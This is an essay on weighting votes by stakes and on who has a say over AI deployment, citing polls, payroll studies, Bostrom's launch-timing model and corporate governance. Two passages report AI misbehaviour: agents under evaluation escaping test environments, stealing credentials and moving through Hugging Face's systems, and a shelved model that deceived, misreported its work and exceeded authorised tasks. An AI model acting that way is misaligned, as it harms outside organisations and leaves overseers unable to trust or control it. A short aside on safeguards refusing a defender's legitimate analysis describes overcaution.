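The two proposals differ when one person has a stake in more decisions than another. Suppose F has a stake of 3 in each of two decisions, while G has a stake of 3 in the first and none in the second. Under independent proportionality, they have the same weight in the first decision. Under a fixed amount of voting power, F might cast half a vote in each, while G could cast a whole vote in the first. G would then have twice F's influence over a decision that mattered equally to both. Goodin and Tanasoca's principle supports this result because F would otherwise have more power overall.

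Angell and Huseby imagine that Albert, who lives in France, and Brita, who lives in Sweden, both fall in love with people in Australia. Australian immigration rules now affect them equally. But France has more influence in the world than Sweden, so Albert already has more power through his vote at home. To equalise their total power, Australia would have to give Albert's vote less weight than Brita's. Angell and Huseby consider this unfair, because France's influence elsewhere doesn't help Albert to live with his partner. They admit that the example is somewhat speculative, since Goodin and Tanasoca don't explain how to measure a state's power.

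A fixed amount of voting power at least prevents rich people from gaining votes by acquiring property in many places. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum need not represent a large interest. A billionaire may have less at stake in an investment than a poor community has in a site central to its way of life. They also suggest that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people with many interests would still have more influence overall than some poor people.

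They reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to give extra weight to people who are worse off, because such a person might support a candidate whose policies made society less just, and the extra weight would then do harm. This objection is fair, but it applies to any argument that justifies weighted votes by their good results. Brighouse and Fleurbaey assume in their theorem that people vote for their own interests, and rely on public discussion to correct mistakes.

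Another of Angell and Huseby's objections seems to misread the proposal. They say it could give a slightly worse-off person whom a decision barely affects a larger stake than someone whose life plans depend on it. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula weights a vote by the difference the decision makes to the voter, adjusted for how well off the voter is. Using square roots as before, suppose a decision would lower F's welfare from 100 to 49 and G's from 81 to 80. The square root of F's welfare falls by 3 and that of G's by about 0.06, so F's vote gets more than 50 times the weight of G's, even though G started out worse off.

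### Preferences or interests

The weights also depend on whether a stake means how strongly someone wants a result or how much the result would affect their life. Quadratic voting, which Posner and Weyl favour, measures how strongly people hold their preferences, while Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by the effects on people's flourishing.

Who gets extra weight depends on how the group measures stakes. In the office, A and B oppose the system and the others support it. Suppose A has grown used to bad treatment at work and no longer hopes for much, while C is passionate about new technology. C is also much worse off than the others, so the group may decide to count effects on C three times.

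| What the weights measure | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Deploy, 6 to 2 |
| Effect on well-being | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Do not deploy, 4 to 3 |
| Effect on well-being, with priority to C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Deploy, 5 to 4 |

Measuring stakes by preferences respects what people say they want, but it gives more influence to those who want things intensely and less to those who have learned to expect little. Brighouse and Fleurbaey raise this problem in the case of women who support decisions that keep them in a subordinate position. Measuring stakes by interests can correct for it, but the group may then have to tell someone that their view of their own life is mistaken. The two measures often overlap because a person's interests depend partly on what matters to them, so Angell and Huseby consider both how important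 an interest is to the person and how much a decision affects it.

The choice of how to measure stakes can also decide the Cambridge housing case from Flanigan and colleagues. If the 90 homeowners in every 100 residents disliked tall buildings enough to have stakes of 12 each, their combined stake would be 1,080, more than the ten renters' 1,000. A measure based on people's need for a home might give this dislike almost no weight.

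### Unequal votes and equal standing

Relational egalitarians hold that justice requires people to live together as equals, with no one ranked above anyone else. Two of them, Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, insist on equal votes. In *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, Bengtson (2020) explains the worry that someone with two votes seems to have power over someone with one, and that a society full of such differences would be a hierarchy.

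Bengtson replies that the effect on people's standing depends on why votes are weighted. Giving white people extra votes because they are white would treat others as inferior, but weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person doesn't imply that those with more votes are wiser or morally more important. He argues that people with different weights can still relate as moral, epistemic, social and empirical equals, and that unequal votes may sometimes be more just.

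This reply works best when different people have the largest stakes in different decisions. If A has three votes on one decision and C has three on the next, neither ranks above the other, but if A always has three, the difference may come to feel like a rank, whatever the official reason for it. The extra votes could also embarrass the people who receive them by making it public that they are poor, ill or easy to replace.

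*Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* defends an account of political equality that explains why unequal power needs special justification. On this view, A could have extra votes, but only for a good enough reason. *Having enough of a say* (2025) argues instead that serious political inequality is wrong because some people don't have enough of a say, so people can object to it without demanding equal power for everyone. That would rule out giving A a weight of 10, which leaves the others with no power. Whether it would also rule out a weight of 3 depends on whether the others have enough of a say when each is decisive in 2 out of 16 combinations of ballots.

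### Disagreement about whose stake is larger

People also disagree about what makes life go well. A may think losing skilled work is a disaster, while E thinks work matters only for the money. If the office gives A three votes, it takes A's side in that dispute before anyone has voted. Equal votes don't require the group to settle whose interests matter most. This may be a better argument for equal votes than the claim that everyone's stakes are equal.

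Angell and Huseby raise a similar objection to weights based on a theory of justice. People disagree about justice, so they should settle the matter democratically instead of building one theory into the weights. Their own proposal has a milder version of the same problem, because someone must still decide which interests count and how strongly a decision affects them.

Defenders of weights can reply that equal votes aren't neutral either, since they give A, whose job is at stake, no more influence than C, who would lose an hour. Lebrun argues in *Should all votes have equal weight?* that the objections to weighting involve a conflict of values that a group already faces when it decides whether to vote at all. To be consistent, a group that chooses to vote should therefore accept weights. But people may choose to vote because counting everyone equally lets them reach a decision without first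 agreeing about their stakes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey make no distinctions in competence between adults above a minimum level because there is no publicly acceptable way to rank them. As a compromise, a group could apply the same test to stakes and use unequal weights only when the difference is so obvious that people with very different views of a good life would recognise it. Losing a home clearly matters more than losing a pleasant view, but it is far less clear whether losing a skilled job matters three times as much as losing a friendly workplace.

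### Being affected and having a right to decide

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that being deeply affected by a decision does not by itself give someone a say in it. In his example, which Warren retells, several people want to marry a woman who loves someone else. Her choice affects them all, but they have no right to vote on it.

Weighting votes by stakes doesn't solve the problem. If the woman has a stake of 10 and each of four rejected suitors has a stake of 3, the suitors would outvote her 12 to 10. The earlier argument that individual rights cover matters in which only one person has a stake doesn't help either, because the suitors' disappointment is real and gives them a stake too.

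Warren replies that the purpose of democracy is to let people govern their own lives, so nobody's preferences should override another person's essential choices. Angell and Huseby similarly say that people's equal moral worth rules out sacrificing the vital interests of some to benefit others, except perhaps in extreme cases. These are good reasons to reject the suitors' claim, but they don't follow from proportionality alone. A group has to decide which choices belong to individuals before it can weight votes on the rest.

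Nozick extended his argument from individuals to states, whose members might claim the right to decide their own affairs even when outsiders suffer. Warren rejects this, arguing that states exist to serve individuals and have no independent right to govern themselves in ways that harm outsiders. His argument would also make it difficult for other organisations to exclude outsiders just by claiming a right to manage their own affairs.

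### People who profit from a wrong

Sometimes the person with the most at stake profits from harming others. Suppose E has been cheating the office's customers, and the five must decide whether to allow an audit that would end the fraud. E would lose 5, and each of the others would gain 1. With weights in proportion to stakes, E could block the audit by 5 to 4.

Angell and Huseby think any reasonable version of the all-affected principle must exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. E's stake in continuing the fraud would then not count. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reach a similar result by measuring stakes with a theory of justice that gives people no claim to stolen money. E might still have a legitimate stake in a later decision, such as how severe the punishment should be.

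Excluding profits from the stakes works for fraud, because almost everyone agrees that fraud is wrong. It is harder to justify when the vote is about whether a profitable practice is wrong, because excluding the profits assumes that it is. But if the profits count, the people who have gained most from the practice get the most votes on whether it should continue.

### Weighing stakes without weighting votes

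Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping one person, one vote and asking voters to weigh everyone's claims before voting. Each person would say how a decision affected them, then judge it impartially, giving more weight to the people it affected more. If all five people in the office did this, they would see that the opponents' stakes added up to 4 and the supporters' to 3, and would vote unanimously against the system. No official would have to rank their interests.

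Warren similarly combines equal political rights with entitlements that depend on people's circumstances, such as schooling for children, treatment for cancer patients, and consultation for communities affected by government plans. People with more at stake can also use the same basic rights more actively to speak and organise.

Both approaches keep votes equal, but neither guarantees that a small group with a lot to lose will win. If C, D and E listen carefully to A and then vote for their own convenience, the office still deploys the system by three votes to two.

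## Who stands to gain or lose from an AI deployment, and how much

In the office example, A's stake of 3 is an assumption. Stakes are much harder to estimate when a company decides whether to release a more capable general AI system, one that can do many kinds of work. The table roughly shows what different people could gain or lose if the company released the system instead of withholding it.

| Who | Size of the stake | Likely direction | Can they foresee the direction? |
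|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors | Very large for a few people | Gain | Usually |
| Users | Small for most | Mixed | Only partly |
| Workers in exposed jobs | Up to a whole livelihood | Loss where AI replaces their work, gain where it helps them | Partly, from their age and occupation |
| People whose systems or data AI may attack | From a few minutes' trouble to ruin | Loss if an attack reaches them | They can't tell whom an attack will hit |
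| The seriously ill | Possibly their lives | Gain, if better medicine arrives in time | Often |
| People in countries without a say | From small to very large | Mixed | Only partly |
| Future people | The quality of their lives, or whether they live at all | Unknown | No |

One person can belong to several of these groups. A programmer may use the system, compete with it for work, own shares in the company that makes it and have a parent with cancer. Everyone also shares any risk that the system causes a catastrophe.

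### Developers, investors and users

Developers and investors can tell most easily whether they will gain or lose from an AI deployment. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion as companies put huge sums into AI. A company that has paid for a new system usually expects to gain by releasing it, and so do employees who own its shares. They may misjudge how much they will gain, but they usually know how they would vote. Investors in a rival company may lose from the same release, and can often foresee it.

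Users have less information about what they stand to gain or lose. Bloomberg Government reported a poll in which 55 per cent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good to society in general, 9 per cent expected more good than harm, and 52 per cent expected equal amounts of each.

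Someone who can keep using an older system, or none at all, has little to lose from using a new one. They may lose more from other people's use of it, for example if it makes fraud more convincing. Most users probably have little at stake in any single release, and it is hard to guess whether they will gain or lose from it.

### Workers in exposed jobs

Some of the best recent evidence about workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from January 2021 to June 2026 for American firms that use the payroll company ADP, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how easily language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do the work.

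Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 per cent of its earlier level instead of 110 per cent). By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

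Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. The declines among young workers were mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it to support their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The same AI release could therefore keep a graduate from getting a first job and make an experienced worker more valuable.

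Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals or resignations. In the office, A already has a job and can vote against the system, but a graduate the office would otherwise have hired has no vote and may never learn that the job would have existed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead when the first version of the study appeared. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, a summary of the new results, the researchers reply that the gap remains when they control for interest rates and kept widening well after rates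 peaked.

That is a good answer about interest rates, but education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Occupations exposed to AI may have suffered for some other reason that affects educated workers. Or AI itself may hurt educated workers more, if language models are best at replacing textbook knowledge.

Several studies have found no rise in overall unemployment. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises such research, reports that the AI developer Anthropic found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed workers and others, and that an International Monetary Fund study of Denmark found no general rise in unemployment. These results are compatible with the payroll data because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they can struggle to find work without much effect on the national unemployment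 rate.

Digital Applied also mentions a 14 per cent fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find jobs in occupations exposed to AI, a result that the researchers call only marginally significant. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other research that found fewer firms hiring young workers for such jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom. Brookings titled its review of this literature *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, which is probably a fair description of what researchers know.

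Workers' own accounts suggest that AI has so far helped more people than it has hurt. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed Americans. About 3 per cent had lost a job because of AI, while 6 per cent had moved into a job that AI created and 9 per cent had received a promotion linked to AI. If these groups don't overlap, five people gained for every one who lost. But the total harm would still exceed the total benefit if losing a job hurt someone more than five times as much as a new role or promotion helped. The poll also left out people without jobs, including those who had lost one to AI and not found another.

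### What people expect for themselves

Americans are much gloomier about jobs in general than about their own. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70 per cent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. But only 30 per cent of workers feared that AI could make their own job obsolete, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Gallup's surveys show a similar gap. In one, 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country within ten years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) describes another, in which 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete.

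Both beliefs can be right. If AI eliminates one job in ten, people who expect fewer jobs are correct, and so are the nine in ten workers who think their own job is safe. The gap therefore doesn't prove that workers are overconfident. To find out, pollsters would need to ask workers how likely they are to lose their jobs and compare the average answer with the share who later lose them.

Poll answers also depend on how the question is worded. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reports that about half of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos pollsters this could happen. A household may contain several workers, so this can be more likely than losing one's own job. Still, in an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults, Americans expected AI to speed up economic growth, though without creating jobs (Berkowitz, *Americans expect a jobless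 AI boom*, 2026).

About 40 per cent of workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to make their jobs better and easier, more than twice the share among those earning under $50,000, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder*. More than half of all workers in that survey thought AI would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, and 6 per cent thought it would benefit workers. High earners may be too confident, since the workers most exposed to AI earn about 47 per cent more than unexposed ones, according to a figure in Digital Applied that apparently comes from a vendor.

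Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 58 to 63 per cent. The larger rise among young adults fits the payroll data, although a young person in an exposed occupation still doesn't know what will happen to them. Even if AI caused the entire 19 per cent gap, about four in five of the jobs young people would otherwise have had in those occupations would still exist.

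Employers could tell workers more about what to expect. Jobs for the Future's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of surveyed workers said their employers had not consulted them about how to use AI at work.

### People whose systems AI may attack

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no say in an OpenAI experiment that harmed it in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, used a malicious dataset to run code on its machines. Over a weekend, the agents collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

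Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents these were. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the incident happened while it was evaluating its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. The agents had also entered the systems of other organisations.

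The harm varied widely. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It advised users to replace the access tokens that let programs into their accounts, a task that might take each of them a few minutes. An attack that destroyed a company's records or exposed its customers' secrets could be ruinous.

Everyone can foresee that an attack would be bad for them, but nobody can say in advance exactly who will be attacked. Many people therefore have a small chance of a large loss, though organisations with valuable data can tell that they face a higher risk than most.

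AI also helped Hugging Face respond to the attack, because language models let the company analyse it in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked requests to examine the attackers' code, because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Releasing a powerful model could therefore harm a company like Hugging Face, but so could withholding one or restricting it too tightly.

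A vote just before a system's release would come too late to prevent this kind of harm, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Outsiders who want protection from such accidents would need some say over how developers test their systems.

### Age, illness and delay

For someone with a fatal illness, faster medical progress could matter more than any job. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines an extreme case, the choice of when to launch AI far more capable than people. He considers only people already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would lower their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

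If x is the chance of failure, an immediate launch increases life expectancy compared with never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The limit is that high because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent and would vary much more between people. Someone with one year to live would increase their life expectancy by accepting any risk below 95 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25 per cent.

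A company can also wait and make the system safer. In Bostrom's model, safety work reduces the remaining risk by a constant proportion each year, but people may die before the launch. Let m be a person's yearly death rate without the system, m₁ their death rate after a successful launch and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula implies that the person does best to wait until the risk of catastrophe falls to

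(m − m₁) / (m + r)

The table applies this to people with different life expectancies, assuming that safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year.

| Years left without the system | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | None | None |
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
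| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 13 years |

The model gives each person the same risk of death every year. But a healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade, so they would have reason to wait even longer than the last row suggests.

Poverty, like age, affects how much people stand to gain or lose. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are bad now have less to lose and more to gain from a successful launch. He also notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. A group that gives priority to worse-off people should therefore launch earlier. Concern for others may lead old people to favor a later launch to protect their grandchildren, and young people to favor an earlier one to save their parents.

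Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the longer they already expect to live, and people who care less about the distant future. Both usually have reason to wait longer, but caring less about the future can be a reason to hurry if life after the launch would be much better. He tentatively favours developing the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years so researchers can test the finished system before full deployment.

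These results apply to an ordinary release only if it would greatly speed up medicine. Bostrom expects systems just short of the one he imagines to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and time to reach patients. Someone with a year to live may therefore gain nothing from the release of a somewhat better AI system, though someone with ten years left is more likely to benefit.

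Critics object to the moral reasoning as well as the numbers. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, writes as a 58-year-old whose own survival is at stake, and calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic said that the calculation assumed away almost every moral and practical problem and had almost no relevance to policy. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complete moral view. He also writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

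Average life expectancy also doesn't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 people out of a hundred and give each of the other three 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years per person, compared with 40 without the launch. Few people would accept those odds without knowing which group they would be in, and if they did know, 97 of the hundred would vote against it.

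### Attitudes to risk

How much risk a person should accept also depends on what they would gain. The economist Charles Jones studied this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

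Economists often measure this with a number θ, called relative risk aversion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which builds on Jones's work, explains that when θ is above 1, even limitless consumption produces only a limited amount of benefit. A simpler gamble than Jones's illustrates the point. Suppose a person values a year of life at six times their current yearly consumption. A release will either multiply that consumption by k for the rest of their life or kill them immediately. The benefit of the extra consumption is

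G = (k^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

or the natural logarithm of k when θ is 1. The person should accept any risk of death below G/(6 + G). The results below come from this invented case, not from Jones.

| Risk aversion, θ | Highest acceptable risk if consumption rises tenfold | If it rises a thousandfold | If it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36% | 79% | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 54% | Approaches 100% |
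| 1.5 | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 14% |

Two people with the same income and the same beliefs about AI can therefore disagree about a release. If θ is 2, no amount of wealth can justify more than a one-in-seven risk of death. A longer life can justify a higher risk, because extra years need not lose value as quickly as extra consumption. Bostrom reports that when Jones let AI reduce mortality as well as raise growth, the tolerable risk was much higher.

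*The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may decide whether to deploy such systems. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, because they will die within decades anyway, while humanity may have a much longer future to lose.

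### People abroad and future people

An AI release in one country can put people in another out of work, expose them to attacks or, at worst, kill them. They may also benefit from the medicines and cheaper services it makes possible. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports an international survey in which most people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Americans were the third most pessimistic, at 71 per cent.

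Bostrom suggests that citizens of the country leading AI development might gain more than others. Its government can tax the developers' profits and spend the money on people who lose their jobs, while other governments may have no such revenue. But people in poor countries have more to gain from better medicine. Many of them could foresee how a release might affect their jobs but not know whether its benefits would reach them.

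Future people's interests differ sharply from those of people alive now. Suppose humanity would last another million years if it avoided extinction, and delaying a launch by one year would lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would then add an expected 1,000 years to human history. For an existing person with 40 years left, the same reduction in risk adds about 1.4 expected years, out of Bostrom's 1,400. But the person also has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during the delay, which is an expected loss of about 35 years.

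In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that an overall judgement would need to consider more than the interests of existing people. People who will be born in any case have a stake in the world they inherit, even if, as some philosophers hold, people who never come into existence lose nothing. Future people can't vote or agree to a voting rule now, so an argument from self-interest can't justify the rule to them.

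### Ninety winners and ten losers

Much depends on what people know. Suppose a release would benefit ninety people by 1 each and harm ten people by 20 each. The group would lose 110 overall.

If everyone knows who the ten are, equal votes approve the release by 90 to 10, while stake-weighted votes reject it by 200 to 90. If nobody can tell who they are, each person expects

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

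and all hundred vote against it, just as the five in the office did when nobody could tell which of them would lose 6.

People often have partial knowledge of whether they will gain or lose. In the next table, some of the ninety winners know that they are safe. Everyone else knows only that the ten losers are among them, and each is equally likely to be one.

| People who know they are safe | What each other person expects | Equal votes | Stake-weighted votes |
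|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1 | Rejected, 100 to 0 | Rejected, 110 to 0 |
| 40 | −2.5 | Rejected, 60 to 40 | Rejected, 150 to 40 |
| 60 | −4.25 | Approved, 60 to 40 | Approved by none of the 40 at risk; rejected, 170 to 60 |
| 90 | −20 | Approved, 90 to 10 | Rejected, 200 to 90 |

Equal votes can therefore fail before any of the ten know they will lose, as long as more than half of the group know they themselves won't.

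Overconfidence can have the same effect. A person votes for the release if they think their chance of being one of the ten is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If everyone put their own chance at 4 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent, each would expect to gain 0.16 and all hundred would approve the release.

People might choose a voting rule before anyone knows who the ten are, then find out before they vote on the release. In that case, a simple majority rule gives each person an expected loss of 1.1. Stake-weighted votes would avoid that loss, and so would equal votes with the 96-out-of-100 threshold from the earlier formula.

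### Where the uncertainty is real

People are most uncertain about whether they will gain or lose when the harm could strike almost anyone. Few users can tell whether a new system will improve their lives overall, and few people know whether an attack will reach their data. Many experienced workers have little idea whether AI will eventually replace them or make them more productive. These people really are behind a veil of uncertainty, although some may feel surer than they should.

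Young people entering occupations where AI automates the work face much less uncertainty about whether they will gain or lose. They can't predict their own careers, but they can see that their prospects are worse than other people's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results every month, which should help students choose careers but will also make it easier to predict who will lose.

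Developers and investors usually know they would gain from a release. People who are seriously ill often know they would lose from a long delay, if the system would speed up medical progress. Both groups' positions are also likely to stay the same from one release to the next, so their wins and losses wouldn't even out over many votes.

Uncertainty about a catastrophe is different because it concerns what will happen to everyone, not which people will lose. A 25-year-old and a patient with two years to live may agree that a launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing them both and still want different launch dates, because each knows their own age and health before the vote.

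Equal votes protect a minority best when most other people think they could end up in it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent of workers were not personally concerned about AI making their jobs obsolete. If workers voted only on their own job security, this group could outvote those who were worried, whether or not they were right to feel safe.

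## Who now has a say over AI deployment, and with what weight

The company that develops an AI system usually decides whether to release it. Governments can sometimes overrule the company, and some developers ask members of the public for advice. Few of the workers, patients and people abroad with large stakes in the decision have a vote. The table compares the main arrangements, including some from outside AI that an AI project could copy.

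| Arrangement | Who votes | How votes count | Does the weight follow exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Directors | Usually equally | No |
| Shareholders' meeting | Shareholders | Usually by number of shares | Only exposure to changes in the company's value |
| Public forum run by a company | Selected participants | Usually equally, and only as advice | No |
| Local council | Councillors whom residents elect | Equally | Partly, because residents live nearby |
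| UN General Assembly | States | Equally | No |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | States | Mostly by economic size | Partly |
| Intelsat, a satellite network | Members | By investment and use | Partly |
| Blockchain project | Token holders | Usually by number of tokens | Only exposure to changes in the token's value |

### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's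 head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model had fallen slightly short of the company's standard.

OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, where it would have done more complex work with less help. Neither the users who missed out on a better tool nor the people who were spared the risk of harm had a vote on the decision to shelve it.

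OpenAI's legal structure determines who can make such a decision. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees a company that must pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It can also halt a model's release on safety grounds, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's plans. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board exercises this power.

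An agreement between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes that mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors must give no weight to stockholders' financial interests in these decisions, even if an investor stands to gain billions from releasing a model.

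Formally, the directors are trustees for everyone the technology affects, but most of those people can't choose or dismiss them and must rely on the nonprofit to do so. Soon after the restructuring in October 2025, the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee and sat only on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the company's directors, but nearly all of them would have been dismissing themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. That would make the nonprofit's check on the company more credible, although two people could still be a small minority of the nonprofit's board.

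### Shareholders, founders and trustees

At most companies, shareholders elect the directors and have one vote per share. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025) report in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings* that, at the very large American companies in the S&P 100, the largest shareholder owns on average more than 10 per cent of the shares and the tenth-largest about 1 per cent.

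Voting weights can be a poor guide to power. If three shareholders hold 45, 35 and 20 per cent of a company's votes, any two of them can outvote the third. When they choose between two options by simple majority, all three therefore have equal power, even though the largest shareholder has more than twice as many votes as the smallest.

With more options, the result can depend on the voting rule. In an example from Hörner and colleagues, the same three shareholders rank five candidates for chief executive. If everyone names one favourite, the largest shareholder's choice wins with 45 per cent, though the other two shareholders rank that candidate last. The other four candidates each win under a different rule: a runoff, a series of head-to-head votes, a points system, or a vote in which people approve several candidates. A board choosing between releasing an AI model, limiting it to a few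 customers, delaying it and abandoning it could face the same problem.

Some founders keep control through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, holds shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns 10 per cent of a company in such shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by the others, and can outvote everyone else combined.

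Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to give some control over its board to people who have no investment in the company. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic and can choose a growing share of its directors, up to a majority. They also choose their own successors. The trustees have less reason than investors to favour a profitable but dangerous release, but people harmed by such a release couldn't vote them out.

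Allen, Anchuri and colleagues warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that unusual corporate structures at AI companies have proved vulnerable to pressure from large stakeholders who want profits and control essential resources such as computing power. A supplier may therefore have more influence than a company's formal voting rules suggest. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen discuss mandatory safety committees on the boards of AI startups. A law requiring these committees would make it harder for a company to abolish its committee under pressure, but the committee's influence would still depend on who appointed its members and what they could stop.

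### Governments and local councils

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they agreed not to oppose its restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain. Both are elected, so residents of their states had some indirect influence over OpenAI's structure that other people lacked. Delaware, with only about a million residents, had a say because OpenAI is incorporated there, not because its residents have more to gain or lose from AI.

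The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has one member from each of the 27 EU countries, and each member has one vote, so the Maltese commissioner's vote counts as much as the German commissioner's. People outside the EU have no vote on the Commission's members, even if its demands lead a developer to change a model worldwide.

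Local governments influence AI through decisions about data centres, which house the computers that train and run it. In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3–2 to sell land for a large data centre called Project Blue. In August, the council of Tucson, the county's largest city, voted 7–0 against annexing the site, which would have given it city water. In December, the council of Chandler, another Arizona city, also rejected a data centre 7–0.

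Electing local officials gives extra influence to people near a data centre, who may face noise, higher bills or pressure on their water supply. But city boundaries only roughly match the people affected. People just outside Tucson may have had more at stake than residents on the far side of the city, but they had no vote for its council. After the council's decision, the developer pursued the project outside the city limits.

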